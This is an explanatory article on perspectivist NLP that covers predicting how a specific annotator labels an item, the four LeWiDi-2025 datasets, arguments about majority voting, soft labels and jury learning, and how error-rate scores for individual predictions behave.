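# Predicting how a specific annotator would label an item, and scoring the prediction

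## What does it mean to predict one annotator's label?

Perspectivist prediction is a natural language processing task in which a model receives a text and the identifier of an annotator, a person who labelled it, and has to output the label that annotator gave. Annotators often disagree, most of all over sarcasm, irony and offence. Dataset builders have usually merged their answers into a single label per item, but perspectivist prediction keeps the answers separate, and the model has to predict each one. The main common test is LeWiDi-2025, the third edition of the Learning With Disagreements shared task, a public competition in which research teams ran their models on the same four datasets.

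One of the four datasets is about sarcasm. It comes from *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024), which uses a scale from 1 to 6, worded as "not at all", "mostly not", "not so much", "somewhat", "mostly" and "completely". The organisers' report, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from the dataset. You walk into a room, Steve is there, and he says "hi!". Four annotators rated how sarcastic the response "hi" is. A812 and A814 gave it 1, A815 gave it 2 and A813 gave it 3.

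An aggregate label turns the four ratings into one, using a rule that the annotators didn't choose, and the result depends on that rule. The most common rating is 1, though only half of the annotators chose it. The average is 1.75, which rounds to 2. For their own experiments, Jang and Frassinelli split the scale in the middle and counted "somewhat" and above as sarcastic. Under that rule, all four annotators agree that the response is not sarcastic.

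A soft label keeps more information by recording the share of annotators who gave each possible answer, which here is 0.5 for a rating of 1, 0.25 each for 2 and 3, and zero for the rest. It shows how opinions were spread but not which annotator gave which rating. The annotator-level target is the original list, with each rating still attached to the person who gave it.

The difference shows up when a model predicts the right set of ratings but assigns some of them to the wrong annotators. Suppose it predicts 3 for A812 and 1 for A813, when their actual ratings are the reverse, and is correct about the other two annotators.

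| | A812 | A813 | A814 | A815 | Soft label (ratings 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| A812 and A813 swapped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Everyone misplaced | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

The swapped prediction matches the soft label perfectly but gets two of the four people wrong. The prediction in the last row also matches the soft label and gets all four wrong. Two 1s, a 2 and a 3 can be assigned to four people in twelve ways, which all produce the same soft label, but only one of them gives every person the correct rating. A model that predicted the soft label exactly but assigned the ratings to people at random would get 1.5 people right on average, fewer than the two it would get by predicting a 1 for everybody.

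Anyone who has the individual ratings can count them to get the soft label. The competition entry in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) predicts each annotator's label and then pools the predictions into a soft label.

### The task in symbols

An annotator *j* gives an item *x* the label *y*. A conventional classifier predicts a label from the item alone, *f*(*x*), while a perspectivist model also uses the annotator, *f*(*x*, *j*), and its output should equal *y*. A function that ignores *j* is an annotator-blind predictor. It gives every annotator of an item the same label, so it can match at most two people on the "hi" item.

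*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola et al., 2025), a framework for evaluating perspectivist models, defines an instance, or test case, as a pair of a text and an annotator, where ordinary evaluation uses only a text. The "hi" item therefore yields four test cases. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) represents these pairs as a matrix with a row for every text, a column for every annotator and a rating in each cell where that annotator labelled that text. Researchers hide some of the known ratings and check the model's predictions against them. Most of the other empty cells have no rating to check against because the annotator never saw the text.

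Every annotator in the LeWiDi-2025 test data also appears in the training data, so the competition only tests how well a model predicts known annotators' labels on new texts. Leonardelli and colleagues list the lack of unseen annotators among its limitations. Lo and colleagues consider unseen people the realistic case, since the users of a finished system are seldom the people who labelled its training data. They also point out that nobody can infer the preferences of a complete stranger. A model needs either some description of the person, such as age or nationality, or a few labels from them.

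The other limit is that *y* is the answer the person gave at the time, even if it was wrong or careless. If the annotator made a slip and the model predicts the correct label instead, the prediction is an error.

The form of *y* varies, and with it the sense in which a prediction can be nearly right:

- Nominal labels are categories without an order, such as ironic and not ironic. A prediction is either right or wrong, and the usual score is a rate of errors.
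- Ordinal labels have an order. A813 rated the response 3, so a prediction of 2 misses by less than a prediction of 6 does, and the score used for scales measures that distance.
- Multilabel answers let one person choose several labels for the same item. It is easiest to treat such an answer as a row of yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible label.

### The four datasets

The competition has data of all three forms. The counts below are those of the organisers.

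| Dataset | Judgment | Items | Annotators | Labels in total | Labels per item | Label type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic is a response? | 7,036 | 872 | 31,984 | 4 to 6 | Ordinal, 1 to 6 |
| MP | Is a reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | 94,342 | 2 to 21 | Nominal, yes or no |
| Par | Do two questions mean the same? | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 4 | Ordinal, -5 to 5 |
| VEN | Does one statement follow from another? | 500 | 4 | 1,933 | 1 to 6 | Multilabel, three labels |

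The figures vary a little between sources. Ignatev and colleagues count 840 annotators for CSC, and their training, development and test sets for VEN total 488 items.

The "hi" item comes from CSC, the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. Jang and Frassinelli first asked 60 people to type responses to 32 imagined situations, then had six other people rate each author's responses. In a second round, 128 people responded to 40 new situations, with four raters per author. The competition's 872 annotators are these outside raters, 360 from the first round and 512 from the second. (The authors also rated their own responses, but they are not counted as annotators.) Each annotator judged a single author and supplied 32 or 40 ratings. Annotators with different authors never judged the same response, so their ratings cannot be compared item by item. If one of them gives higher ratings, the reason may be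 that the author they read was more sarcastic.

MultiPICo (MP) consists of short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Crowd workers decided whether the reply was ironic given the post, and each item has about five labels on average. In the organisers' example, someone posts "Oh dear" and gets the reply that it's ok, wine has fixed everything. All three annotators called the reply ironic. When annotators all agree, the three kinds of target are the same, and a model doesn't need information about the annotator to predict the label.

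In Par, annotators rated pairs of questions from the website Quora by how closely one paraphrases the other. Four annotators rated the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" as -1, -3, 5 and 4. No rating was more common than the others, and the average of 1.25 describes neither the two annotators who saw a close paraphrase nor the two who did not. The soft label assigns 0.25 to each of the four ratings, but it does not show which annotator gave which rating.

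*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents VEN, a dataset for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether a hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral), assuming that a given premise is true. The four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could choose more than one label for an item, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could also answer "I don't know", and did so 331 times. The number of labels therefore varies between items, and the same four people can give one item six labels in total and another item only one.

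For the premise "yeah i can believe that" and the hypothesis "I agree with what you said.", two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. If each answer is written as a yes or no for contradiction, entailment and neutral, in that order, the first two annotators answered no-yes-no and the other two answered no-no-yes. Someone who found both entailment and neutral plausible would have answered no-yes-yes. The soft label for VEN therefore gives the share of annotators who answered "yes" to each of the three labels, and these shares can add up to more than 1.

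VEN also shows that the target is a record of what an annotator chose at the time. At least a month after the first round, the same four people judged whether each label-explanation pair made sense, including their own. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933. The competition uses only the first round, so a model must also predict the 221 labels that annotators gave but later did not uphold.

Two of the four datasets have full or nearly full matrices, and the other two have mostly empty ones. Par has 500 rows, 4 columns and no gaps, and VEN is close to that. In CSC about 0.5% of the cells hold a rating, and in MP about 1%. With the competition's split, a model has about 30 training labels for the average CSC annotator and 400 for each annotator in Par. However, the test sets of Par and VEN have only 50 items each, compared with 3,756 in MP. Par's test set contains 200 individual ratings, so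 each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

In the dense pair, one can also check that annotators differ as people, and not just because they saw different texts. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, compared the four VEN annotators with one another. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.31 and 0.41 for every pair. The four also used the labels in different proportions. One chose neutral most often and entailment least often, and another chose contradiction more than anyone else. Since all four labelled the same items, differences in the items cannot explain this. But agreement should be higher on an ordinary sample of inference items, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the VEN items from a collection in which earlier annotators had already disagreed.

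### How the competition came to score individuals

A disaggregated dataset keeps every label together with an annotator identifier. Publishing one does not commit anyone to predicting individual annotators' labels. In their survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024), Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, which stops at collecting and analysing individual labels, from strong perspectivism, which uses them to train or test models. They add that in much work on learning from disagreement, researchers train models on many labels per item but test them on an aggregate label.

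The first LeWiDi competition was somewhat like this. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) assembled five datasets of language and images, for tasks ranging from tagging parts of speech in tweets to judging which of two jokes is funnier. Each model received two scores. The F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, compared its output with one correct label per item, and cross-entropy measured how poorly its predicted probabilities matched the soft label. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted results.

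*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition. The organisers dropped the images and chose four text datasets on hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensive language, reasoning that a single correct label makes little sense for such judgments. They made cross-entropy the main score and F1 an extra. One of their examples shows why they trusted the aggregate label less. When a user told a chatbot "you smell kinda fishy", two annotators called this abusive and two did not, so the organisers chose the majority label at random. About 30 teams took part. The data files listed the annotators' identifiers, so a team could have modelled individuals, but neither score would have measured whether it matched the right labels to the right people.

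LeWiDi-2025 stopped scoring the aggregate label and split the competition into two tasks. In Task A, systems predict the soft label, as before. In Task B, they predict each annotator's label, given the annotator's identifier. On the "hi" item, swapping the predictions for A812 and A813 lowers the score only in Task B. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and nine appear in the Task B ranking.

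## Why predict individuals instead of the majority label?

Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace criticism of the single correct label back to at least 2015 in their survey, *Beyond Consensus*. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed "data perspectivism", under which dataset builders keep every annotator's opinion instead of a single gold standard. They meant this for subjective tasks and for less subjective ones such as medical decision making. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to model evaluation in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They attributed disagreement to differences between people, ambiguity in the item or the task, and inconsistency that comes from the context.

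Of these causes, only differences between people give a model something to learn about a particular annotator. If an item is ambiguous to everybody, each annotator's choice of reading may be due to chance, and a soft label describes the result just as well. Several of the usual arguments against majority voting therefore support keeping all the labels, but don't by themselves support predicting each annotator's label.

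### Majority voting removes minority views

A majority vote discards every label except the most common one. This does little harm if different annotators are outvoted each time, but more if the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted for the same reason.

In HS-Brexit, one of the datasets in the 2023 competition, six annotators marked 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three were not. In their report on the competition, Leonardelli and colleagues found that whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the three immigrants saw hate speech and the other three did not. Those votes were ties. But if only one of five annotators had been a Muslim immigrant, and the others had voted like the second group, the majority label for each of these tweets would have been "not hateful", by four votes to one. Six people can't represent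 two populations, but carelessness would not produce such a one-sided pattern.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that dataset builders have confused two meanings of "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a post attacks may understand the post better than the other annotators do, in which case the average label is the one that reflects prejudice. They also cite evidence that aggregate labels match white annotators' labels more closely than those of other annotators.

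The outvoted minority is often not a demographic group, which is a reason to keep track of individuals and not only of groups. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies in which gender, age or education did not predict who disagreed, and others in which social media habits and opinions about online toxicity did. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination", which is too broad a claim for annotation in general.

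Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add the technical objection that majority labels can contradict one another even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose Ann and Bea consider a certain insult hateful, while Cem and Dan do not. If Ann, Bea and Cem label a post with this insult, the majority label is "hateful". If Bea, Cem and Dan label a nearly identical post, the majority label is "not hateful". A model trained on the majority labels then gets two conflicting examples, although all four annotators applied their own standards consistently.

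### Some questions have no single right answer

People can understand a question and still answer it differently. For example, they would probably disagree about whether "hi" is a sarcastic reply to "hi!". Fleisig and colleagues argue that this also happens in tasks that look factual. Annotators of photographs disagree on whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. In an experiment they describe, researchers asked some annotators whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. The second group was less willing to say yes, presumably because they were thinking of the consequences. Some answers are still wrong. A painting of a bird can be labelled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat", and Fleisig and colleagues criticise researchers for seldom stating which answers they would accept.

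A soft label has room for several right answers too, so the argument only favours individual predictions if annotators differ in stable ways. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, looked for such differences in VariErr NLI, the full dataset from which the competition took VEN. In the notation used above, they write the answer that annotator *j* believes to be right for item *x* as

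*μ*(*x*, *j*) = *μ*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*, *j*),

a shared reading plus a personal deviation. The recorded label also depends on how hard the item is, on the annotator's general habits and on momentary lapses. If *δ* is always zero, each item has one true label, and a vote is a sensible way to estimate it.

Chew and colleagues used the second round, in which the annotators judged one another's labels, to estimate how much the chance of approval varied by judge, by item and by pair of annotators. The standard deviations, in log-odds, were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items and 0.48 for pairs. The variation between pairs means that some annotators accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general leniency would explain. Chew and colleagues call this "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences in interpretation, because two people may also agree by relying on the same shortcut. Four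 of the sixteen pairs consist of an annotator judging their own labels, so part of the effect may come from people favoring their own answers. The large variation between items shows that shared difficulty matters as well.

### Individual predictions can be recombined

A model that predicts individuals allows its users to decide later whose opinions should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this purpose. It first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new text. The person running the system then describes a jury, for instance twelve seats with half of them for women. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages:

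verdict(*x*) = median over draws *t* of (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*, *j*), summed over the *n* jurors *j* in draw *t*.

If all three immigrant annotators in HS-Brexit would call a tweet hateful and the other three would not, its soft label is 0.5. A twelve-seat jury with nine seats for the immigrants' group gives 0.75, and one with three seats for that group gives 0.25. Nobody can calculate either number from the 0.5 alone. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, or choose a different jury based on the text's topic.

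Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset. Using the juries changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. The researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on aggregate labels.

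The 14% shows that it matters who is on the jury, but not that the new verdicts are better. That depends on who ought to decide, which the moderators had to settle themselves. Jury learning makes this choice explicit, whereas a majority vote leaves it to whoever signed up to label. A practical weakness of jury learning is that it relies on predicted votes, which tend to be less accurate for annotators who often dissent. A group with few members in the dataset will also be represented by the same few people every time.

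### Does modelling individuals improve the soft label?

Some researchers claim only that predicting each annotator's label and pooling the results gives a better soft label than predicting the soft label directly. Two teams in the 2023 competition tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018, and got opposite results. The table gives cross-entropy, where lower is better. "Item" is a model that makes one prediction per text, and "pooled" is one that predicts each annotator's label and combines the predictions.

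| Dataset | Annotators | SafeWebUH, item | SafeWebUH, pooled | iLab, item | iLab, pooled | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 0.309 | 0.169 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.235 |
| ArMIS (sexism, in Arabic) | 3 | 0.575 | 0.268 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 0.469 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 8 | 0.236 | not tested | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| MD (offensive tweets) | over 800 | 0.508 | not tested | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.472 |

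Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, trained a separate model for each annotator and averaged the probabilities. They report that this lowered cross-entropy by an average of 0.21 across three comparisons on two datasets: 0.140 on HS-Brexit, 0.196 on HS-Brexit with extra information about the annotators, and 0.307 on ArMIS. They left out the other two datasets because the annotators changed from item to item.

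These numbers are doubtful because Shahriar and Solorio report a cross-entropy of 0.083 on HS-Brexit for their pooled model with the extra information, which is lower than a perfect model should score on the full dataset. Cross-entropy can't reach zero when annotators disagree, even if the model predicts every soft label exactly. The six HS-Brexit annotators agree on 69% of the tweets, and those tweets can score zero. Each of the remaining tweets scores at least 0.45, the value for a split of five to one, so a perfect model would average at least 0.31 × 0.45, or about 0.14. Either the test tweets caused far less disagreement than the rest, or Shahriar and Solorio calculated the score differently from the organisers. (Their printed formula has one term per item, and it would leave out part of the score if they applied it to only one of the two labels.) They did not submit the pooled predictions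 to the competition. Their official entries, which predicted the soft label directly, came ninth on HS-Brexit and eleventh on ArMIS. The reduction of 0.21 is weak evidence until someone repeats it with the official scoring.

In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) used one BERT model with a separate output layer for each annotator, a design they adapted from Davani and colleagues. It did worse than an ordinary BERT on all four datasets. They had expected it to do well on ArMIS, where the same three annotators, a self-described conservative man, moderate woman and liberal woman, labelled every tweet. But it got its worst score on ArMIS, and they concluded that the method may not suit datasets with distinct opinions.

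The table suggests a different reading, that the per-annotator model had too little data. The ordinary BERT also did very badly on ArMIS, and the per-annotator model trailed it by only 0.12, the smallest gap of the four datasets. On MD, where most annotators labelled few tweets, the gap was 0.67. Vitsakis and colleagues found that an additional hidden layer helped, and they mention that ArMIS has only 657 training tweets, while Davani and colleagues had tens of thousands of items. So the study shows that per-annotator output layers can fail when data are scarce, but it is weaker evidence about whether distinct opinions are hard to model.

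The 2025 results look better for pooling. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the top three systems in the overall soft-label ranking, Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter, all predicted individuals' labels first and derived the soft labels from them. The organisers take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions in general. But the team PromotionGo tied for first on the irony dataset without modelling annotators, while twinhter came fifth and DeMeVa sixth. Another team, Uncertain Mis(Takes), did the same on VEN by measuring how much a language model's explanations for an item conflicted. The entries also used different language models and training data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of pooling.

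In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning study, the model of individuals was off from the aggregate toxicity ratings by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the best existing classifier, but the two models also differed in architecture. Pooled predictions of individual labels can clearly compete with direct predictions of the aggregate, but none of these studies shows that they are reliably better.

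### How much of the disagreement is error?

The traditional view is that annotators disagree mostly because they make mistakes. They misread, get tired or click the wrong button. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) found that annotators contradict themselves on roughly a quarter of repeated items. If most disagreement is error, a model that predicts individual labels is learning to reproduce mistakes, and a majority vote is a simple way to remove them.

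In one VariErr NLI item, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people, and the hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One of them also chose entailment, with the explanation that "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with the text. In the second round, all four rejected this explanation, including the annotator who wrote it.

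Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotators who chose it later rejected all their own explanations for it. They also tried a stricter test, in which at least two of the other three annotators must approve an explanation.

| | First round | Approved by its own author | Approved by two or more others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
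| Different labels per item, on average | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Errors are common, but they account for only part of the disagreement between annotators. The 500 items received 878 labels, counting each different label once per item, and 129 of these counted as errors. If annotators always agreed, each item would have exactly one label. The average was 1.76 with the errors included and 1.50 without them, so about two thirds of the disagreement remained after the annotators rechecked the labels. Under a stricter test, a little over a third remained.

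Both tests have a bias. When annotators reviewed their own labels, they also saw everyone else's explanations, so some may have changed their minds instead of discovering a mistake. The test by other annotators is a kind of vote, so a reading that only one person finds convincing can fail it. Since the items came from a collection with known disagreement, the proportions may not hold for ordinary data.

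The same data show how well voting filters out errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels by how many annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Rare labels are therefore much more likely to be errors, but deleting those 100 would also remove 58 valid labels.

Errors also vary between people. Chew and colleagues found that the tendency to reject one's own labels differed a lot between the four annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). They interpret this as support for individual truths, but it could equally mean that some annotators were more careless or more self-critical than others. A model that learns such a habit will predict that person's labels better without having learned anything about their views. Fleisig and colleagues recommend screening annotators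 by whether they agree with their own earlier labels, or whether they correctly label a few items with obvious answers, because neither check penalises unusual opinions.

### Could better guidelines remove the disagreement?

Annotators can also disagree because nobody told them what to look for. If the instructions don't define "hateful", each annotator will use their own definition, and it seems better to fix the instructions than to model the resulting disagreement.

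In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply the view set out in the guidelines. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. Annotators in the first group, who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement for more than two people) of 0.20. The second group was given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its members agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group was asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

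Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. For many purposes, detailed guidelines are therefore enough. A social media company, for example, needs a model that applies its content policy. When two moderators disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the policy has a gap, and there is no point in predicting each moderator's label. Outsiders can also read written guidelines and object to them.

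However, the groups answered different questions. The experiment doesn't show that the people with guidelines changed their minds about what is hateful, only that they stopped reporting their own views. Somebody also has to choose the view the guidelines express, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude marginalised people much as a vote can. Even good guidelines leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because such datasets record neither a policy nor a range of opinions.

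### Are soft labels enough?

Someone who rejects majority voting may still not need individual predictions. For example, a newspaper that moderates comments may want to know that a fifth of its readers would find a comment offensive, but not need to know how a particular annotator would label it.

Soft labels also work where individual modelling fails. In MD, annotators labelled between 1 and 1,988 tweets each, and 91% of them are missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets. Vitsakis and colleagues call individual modelling unfeasible for such data.

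Predicting individuals also raises privacy concerns, because an annotator identifier connects all of a person's answers. ArMIS publishes the gender and political position of its three annotators together with their judgments on sexism in 943 tweets. LeWiDi-2025 includes the age, gender, nationality and education of the four VEN annotators, one of whom is the first author of the VEN paper. Colleagues might well be able to identify people in such small groups. Fleisig and colleagues describe a trade-off between richer data and annotators' privacy, and add that collecting more labels from minorities burdens them if they get nothing in return. Soft labels avoid much of the privacy risk, though a unanimous one still reveals each annotator's answer.

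Gordon and colleagues reply that a designer usually needs to know more than how many people disagree. If 40% of annotators find a comment toxic, it matters whether they are the people it is aimed at. The share may also be a poor estimate. With four randomly chosen annotators, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.25, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 annotators. Röttger and colleagues likewise think a representative picture takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. If the pool is skewed, adding more annotators of the same kind won't help. Someone has to reweight the answers, which requires knowing something about who gave them.

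A compromise would be to publish one soft label for each group of annotators, which would allow reweighting without exposing anyone's complete record. This works as long as the groups capture the differences that matter, but for many tasks the usual demographic groups do not.

### Which target fits which purpose?

A single label is the right target when a question's answer doesn't depend on who is asked, but that label need not come from a vote. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where everyone counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, where only some people count. Medical questions belong at the expert end, because polling untrained people would not improve the answer. Applying a written policy is similar, because the guidelines determine which label is correct.

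Soft labels suit questions about a population, such as how many readers would find a reply ironic. Answering these questions requires a large group of annotators that resembles the population.

Predicting individual labels is worth the extra effort when the output concerns particular people, as with a filter that follows one user's idea of what is offensive, a hand-picked jury, or research into how annotators differ. The predictions require enough labels from each person and labeling habits stable enough to learn.

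When it is unclear which kind of question a dataset contains, Chew and colleagues suggest looking at the sources of variation in the labels. If most of the variation is between items, a consensus label is defensible. If much of it is between annotators, or between pairs of them, they recommend models that take the annotator into account or predict a distribution. The method needs annotators who labelled the same items, so it would not work well on CSC.

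Predicting a person's opinion accurately doesn't settle how a system should use the prediction. Fleisig and colleagues see no harm in explaining a scientific result differently to students at different levels, but they object to a system supporting misinformation because the user believes it, even though the system would have predicted that user's opinion correctly.

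## How is a prediction scored when the labels have no order?

LeWiDi-2025 scores predictions for its irony dataset, MultiPICo, by error rate, which is the share of annotators whose label the model got wrong. For VEN, where annotators could choose several labels, it uses an adapted version. Lower is better for both scores, and 0 is perfect.

### The error rate

For an item with *a* annotators, Leonardelli and colleagues define the error rate as

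ER = 1 − (*a* − Σ|*t* − *p*|) / *a*,

where *t* is an annotator's true label, *p* is the predicted one, and the sum runs over the item's annotators. With "ironic" written as 1 and "not ironic" as 0, the difference |*t* − *p*| is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. The sum then counts the mistakes, and the fraction is the share of correct predictions. The formula simplifies to

ER = Σ|*t* − *p*| / *a*.

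Suppose five annotators gave an item the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and a model predicts 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The model is wrong only about the third annotator, so the error rate is 1 − (5 − 1)/5 = 0.2.

The score for a dataset is the average over its items. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, describe it as one minus accuracy, which is exact if all items have the same number of annotators. In MultiPICo the number ranges from 2 to 21, so a single mistake adds 0.5 to the score of an item with 2 annotators and less than 0.05 to the score of an item with 21.

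The organisers' random baseline scored 0.499 on MultiPICo, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two labels. Their most-frequent baseline always predicts 0, so it is wrong whenever the true label is 1 ("ironic"). It scored 0.316, which means that about 32% of the labels on an average test item were "ironic".

The error rate formula is easy to get backwards. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) gives it as 1 − Σ|*t* − *p*|/*a*, which is accuracy. In the paper's own evaluation on VEN, four of the five models have an "error rate" of 0.705 and an F1 score of 70.5, while the fifth has 0.695 and 69.5. These "error rates" are probably accuracies, because an error rate of 0.7 would be far worse than guessing, and the competition's website gave all five models 0.350. If so, the fifth model was the worst, and the paper's conclusion that it lowered the error rate slightly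 although its F1 got worse is wrong.

A model may be unsure what an annotator will answer, but it gains nothing by submitting a number between 0 and 1. If the annotator answers 1 with probability *q*, the expected cost of predicting *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

This is linear in *p*, so the prediction that minimizes it is 1 if *q* is above a half and 0 if *q* is below. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) therefore had their model calculate a probability for each label and submitted the most probable one.

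The error rate doesn't capture everything a model learns about annotators. A model may learn that one person calls a certain reply ironic with probability 0.05 and another does so with probability 0.45. The best prediction for both is still 0 (not ironic), so the error rate is the same as for a model that doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why the formula fails with three classes

The formula subtracts one label from another, which makes sense only because the two labels are written as 0 and 1. If they were written as −1 and 1, every mistake would count double.

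The problem is worse with three classes. Suppose each annotator chooses one of contradiction, entailment and neutral, and a researcher numbers them 0, 1 and 2. If the true label is contradiction, predicting entailment counts as an error of 1 and predicting neutral as an error of 2, as if neutral were further from contradiction than entailment is. Numbering the classes differently would change the score of the same predictions. If all five annotators of an item chose contradiction and the model predicts neutral for each of them, the errors add up to 10 and the error rate is 1 − (5 − 10)/5 = 2, or 200%.

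A version that works for any number of classes has to count mismatches:

ER = (number of annotators for whom *t* ≠ *p*) / *a*.

The two versions agree when the labels are written as 0 and 1. The competition never applies the published formula to three classes, because it splits VEN into yes-or-no questions. But anyone who reuses the formula on other data should check how the labels are numbered.

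### The best score without knowing the annotators

On the item with labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, an annotator-blind predictor can answer 1 for everybody and be wrong about two people, or answer 0 and be wrong about three. The best it can do is 0.4. In general, if a share *s* of an item's annotators chose a label, predicting that label for everyone costs 1 − *s*, so the lowest possible cost is

floor = 1 − (share of the commonest label).

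The floor is 0 when the annotators are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly between two labels. Its average over the test items is the best score a predictor can reach without using the annotator's identity.

Only a score below this average proves that a model told individuals apart. A score below the floor on a single item can be luck. Someone who flips a coin for each of the five annotators makes at most one mistake 19% of the time (6 out of 32 cases).

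A model that scores above the floor may still have learned a good deal about its annotators, because it can miss the floor by misjudging the texts. Reaching the floor requires the label most annotators chose on every test item, and a real model has to predict that label from the text. Ignatev and colleagues give an example from MultiPICo in which someone reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?" The reply looks like a plain question, but more than half of the annotators called it ironic. A model that predicts "not ironic" for everyone is wrong about most of them, while the floor for the item is below 0.5.

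The organisers' most-frequent baseline is a much weaker standard than the floor, since it gives every item the same label without looking at the text. A model can beat it by recognising irony a little better, without learning anything about individual annotators. Ruiz and colleagues instead describe the baseline as each annotator's most common label. That version also ignores the text, but it is not annotator-blind, because it would predict 1 on every item for an annotator who usually answers "ironic".

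The error rate also doesn't reward predicting disagreement unless the model can identify who will disagree. As on the "hi" item, assigning the right mix of labels at random is worse than assigning everyone the most common label. With the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the expected error rate is 0.48 for random assignment and 0.4 for the most common label.

### When annotators can choose several labels

For VEN, Leonardelli and colleagues treat each of the three labels as a separate yes-or-no question, calculate the error rate for each question and average the results. This is the multilabel error rate (MER). With *L* possible labels, the score for one item is

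MER = (1/*L*) Σ (Σ|*t* − *p*| / *a*),

where the inner sum runs over annotators and the outer one over labels. Every *t* and *p* is now a yes (1) or a no (0), so the numbering problem doesn't arise.

The table shows what different predictions cost for an annotator who chose only entailment.

| Prediction | Questions answered wrongly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 0 |
| No label at all | entailment | 1/3 |
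| Entailment and neutral | neutral | 1/3 |
| Neutral | entailment, neutral | 2/3 |
| All three labels | neutral, contradiction | 2/3 |
| Neutral and contradiction | all three | 1 |

The organisers intended the scoring to penalise partly correct answers less than completely wrong ones, and it does. As a side effect, an empty answer, which no annotator could have meant as a judgment, receives only half the penalty of a wrong label.

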